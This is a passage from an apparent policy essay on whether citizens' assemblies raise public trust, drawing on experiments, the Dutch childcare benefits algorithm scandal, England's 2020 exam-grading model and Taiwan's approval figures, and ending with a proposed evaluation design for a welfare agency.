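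Every respondent in the Irish experiment faced a decision they opposed, so the assembly had disagreed with them if the government followed it and agreed with them if the government ignored it. Respondents in the second group may have been pleased that fellow citizens took their side, which could hide some irritation at the government. The experiment also measured fairness and acceptance, not trust in the government. Ireland has held several national assemblies, and some of their proposals were not acted on, so people there may expect less. The Flemish sample contained too many older, educated and politically interested men.

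People can judge a decision more harshly when they have been heard and then ignored than when they never spoke. In a laboratory game, one player divided $20 and always kept $17. People who had been allowed to speak before the division thought it less fair than people who had said nothing.

None of these experiments tested what happens when a government rejects advice and explains why. Esaiasson and two colleagues came closer, using a Swedish experiment on immigration policy and a real case. They found that politicians gained more by listening and explaining themselves than by following majority opinion. But people had to believe that the politicians had paid attention, and those who lost were hard to convince. This supports requiring governments to answer each recommendation, though a form letter probably won't work.

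### Experiments on AI in government

Few experiments have tested trust and AI policy together, and none has measured whether an assembly on AI changes the wider public's trust. Most measure how people react when a government uses AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes one in Britain that covered welfare, taxes and bail. One group read about a task done by humans, another read about AI and its benefits, and a third read about the benefits along with one of three risks: that nobody could assess the AI's decisions, that the government would come to depend on it, or that citizens couldn't contest the results. Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government but made people feel less in control. Reading about a risk as well lowered both trust and the feeling of control.

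So a government can gain trust by describing only the advantages of its AI, at least until someone else describes the risks. An assembly that questions engineers and claimants who were wronged will bring out those risks, so it could reduce trust even if it does its job well.

A German experiment, described in the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), compared ways of dividing decisions between people and machines. Participants saw AI as more legitimate when it supported officials, and consistently saw fully automated decisions as illegitimate. This fits the value priority that the Belgian citizens' panel reached, and suggests that trust may depend on what the priority is as well as how people arrived at it.

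*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) tested a process in which an AI interviewer asked people about their experiences with a policy topic, and a visual display then showed predicted support for the policy alongside those experiences. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, all of whom faced a decision they had opposed, using the display raised trust, perceived legitimacy and understanding of other people's views. If the result replicates, an assembly could publish members' stories with its vote counts at little cost. But the sample was small, and exploring a display takes far more attention than glancing at a headline.

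### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as cheats. It often demanded back a whole year's childcare benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, which left families tens of thousands of euros in debt. From 2013, officials chose which claims to examine with the help of an algorithm that scored each claim for risk, based partly on whether the applicant was Dutch. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

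A survey in 2014 would probably have found little gap between policy and public opinion. After a much-publicised fraud the year before, politicians of most parties wanted a hard line on benefit cheats, and many voters probably did too. They weren't thinking of a nurse who had filled in a form wrongly. Officials pursued this popular aim in ways that violated values most people hold, including equal treatment and some proportion between a mistake and its punishment.

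Even a perfectly accurate algorithm wouldn't have solved this, because the authority would still have taken back the full benefit from a parent who had underpaid by €100. The courts upheld that practice until 2019. Families were singled out through errors and discrimination, and the harshness of the rule then determined how much they suffered.

Secrecy kept the problem going. Parents who asked what they had done wrong got no proper answer, and some who requested their files received mostly blacked-out pages. Officials weren't told why the algorithm had selected the claims they checked. Of the three causes, secrecy probably damaged trust the most, because it made a bad rule that parliament could have changed look like a deliberate wrong.

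The effect on national trust is harder to isolate. Dutch people's trust in national politics fell steeply during 2021, but the early pandemic surge of support for governments was also fading then, and the parties took a record 299 days to form a new coalition. The prime minister's party still came first in the election two months after the resignation. Parents who lost their homes may never trust the tax authority again, but that would barely change the national average.

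### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed English schools in 2020, the exams regulator, Ofqual, had to award A-level grades without exams. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. A statistical model then adjusted the grades, largely to match the school's results in earlier years. It lowered almost 40% of the teachers' grades. Pupils in very small classes kept the grades their teachers had submitted, which favoured private schools. After four days of protests, the government let pupils have their teachers' grades if these were higher.

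Here the main cause was a conflict of values. The model did roughly what Ofqual had designed it to do, keeping grades comparable with those of previous years. Without it, the share of top grades rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. But under the model, a brilliant pupil at a school that had never had a top grade could hardly get one, and most people thought national consistency could not justify this.

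Ofqual had consulted the public in April 2020 and received over 12,000 responses, broadly in favour of its approach. Respondents had agreed to a principle before seeing how it would affect a particular pupil. A small group shown that pupil's case could have found the problem in an afternoon, though there was little time to convene one.

Ofqual's secrecy made matters worse. It had explained its general approach, but published the full method, which ran to more than 300 pages, only on the day pupils got their results. The Royal Statistical Society had offered two experts, but they declined to take part because they would have had to sign a strict confidentiality agreement. With more openness, the argument might have taken place in July, when the model would have been easier to change.

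The government closed the gap within days, so the case is a rough test of whether closing such a gap restores trust. Pupils got what they wanted only by protesting, so they had little reason to think Ofqual would treat the next year's pupils better.

### Taiwan's rise from 9% to 70%

Audrey Tang, who helped build Taiwan's online consultations, has often said that trust in the government rose from 9% in 2014 to over 70% in 2020. Advocates of participation cite these figures more than any others. They appear to be presidential approval ratings, which measure something narrower and more changeable than trust in institutions. They also describe two presidents from rival parties, Ma Ying-jeou and Tsai Ing-wen, so some of the rise came from voters replacing an unpopular leader.

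The years in between are the best evidence against the claim. By the end of 2018, the online consultations had been running for about four years, and Tsai's approval was around a quarter. Most of the rise came in the next 18 months, when protests in Hong Kong rallied many Taiwanese behind Tsai's firmness towards China, and the government kept COVID-19 out so well that only seven people died of it in 2020. When a serious outbreak began in May 2021, approval fell sharply, although the consultations continued.

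Participation may have helped indirectly. Volunteer programmers, for example, used open government data to map which pharmacies had masks in stock, and years of co-operation with officials had made this easier. If the effect was indirect, people approved of the government because it was handling the pandemic well, and participation was one of several things that helped it do so. To show a direct effect, researchers would have to compare trust among people who used the consultations and similar people who didn't, before and after the consultations.

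### How few people hear of an assembly

If 5% of a population hear of an assembly and their trust rises by 10 points, national trust rises by half a point (0.05 × 10). With trust at about 40%, a pollster would need to interview around 74,000 people before the assembly and another 74,000 afterwards for a change that small to exceed the margin of error.

Ten points is also a high estimate. The largest gain in trust in Flanders was 0.20 on a scale with six steps, or about 3% of its length. If 5% of people heard of an assembly and their trust rose by that much, the national average would rise by less than 0.2 points out of 100. The assembly's members are too few to affect a national figure.

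An assembly can raise national trust more if more people hear about it. Germann and colleagues cite a survey in which about two-thirds of Irish voters had heard of the assembly whose work preceded the abortion referendum, and a 10-point rise in trust among them would add almost 7 points to the national average. But bad news reaches more people than good news. Suppose 5% of people hear that the welfare agency held an assembly, and their trust rises by 10 points. Another 15% hear only that the minister rejected its main recommendation, and their trust falls by 4 points. National trust then falls by 0.1 points, slightly worse than if the agency had held no assembly.

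### What an evaluation should measure

An agency that wants to know whether its assembly affected trust should run an experiment rather than wait for the next national poll. It could recruit 8,000 people before the assembly meets and send a random half of them a plain account of the recommendations, followed later by the agency's reply, including anything it rejected. With 4,000 people in each half, a difference in trust of more than about 2 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. This would measure the effect of hearing about the assembly, so to estimate the national effect, the agency would have to multiply the result by the share of the public that actually hears about it.

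The survey questions should be about the agency itself. The OECD finds that people trust the civil service, the courts and local government considerably more than the national government, and an answer about "the government" will mostly reflect what people think of the prime minister. It makes sense to survey the same people at least four times: before the assembly, after its recommendations, after the reply, and a year after the new rules take effect. The evaluation should report separately on people who disagree with the outcome, because those who agree with it are easy to please, and on claimants, because they have the most contact with the agency but are too few to affect the average.

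Alongside trust, someone independent should measure whether the agency deserves it. In the welfare case, that means tracking wrongful refusals, the share of appeals that succeed, and how many of the fictitious but valid claims placed in the queue are granted by caseworkers. It also means checking whether the agency kept the promises in its reply. If these figures improve and trust doesn't, either people haven't heard about the improvement or they still distrust the agency because of its past. If trust rises without any improvement in the figures, the agency has misled people, perhaps unintentionally.

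The second result is more dangerous. Suppose the agency wrongly refuses 500 people a month, and 30% of them appeal. If a well-publicised assembly persuades people that the agency is careful, and the share who appeal falls to 20%, another 50 eligible people go without money each month because they believed a wrong refusal. Something like this happened in the Netherlands, where parliament and the courts trusted the tax authority for years and assumed that the parents were at fault. The OECD acknowledges in an earlier report on its trust surveys that critical views can be a sign of a healthy democracy.

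An agency that reports its errors honestly may lose trust even as it improves. If it cut wrongful refusals from 500 a month to 200 and published both figures, many people would learn for the first time that it had wrongly refused anyone.
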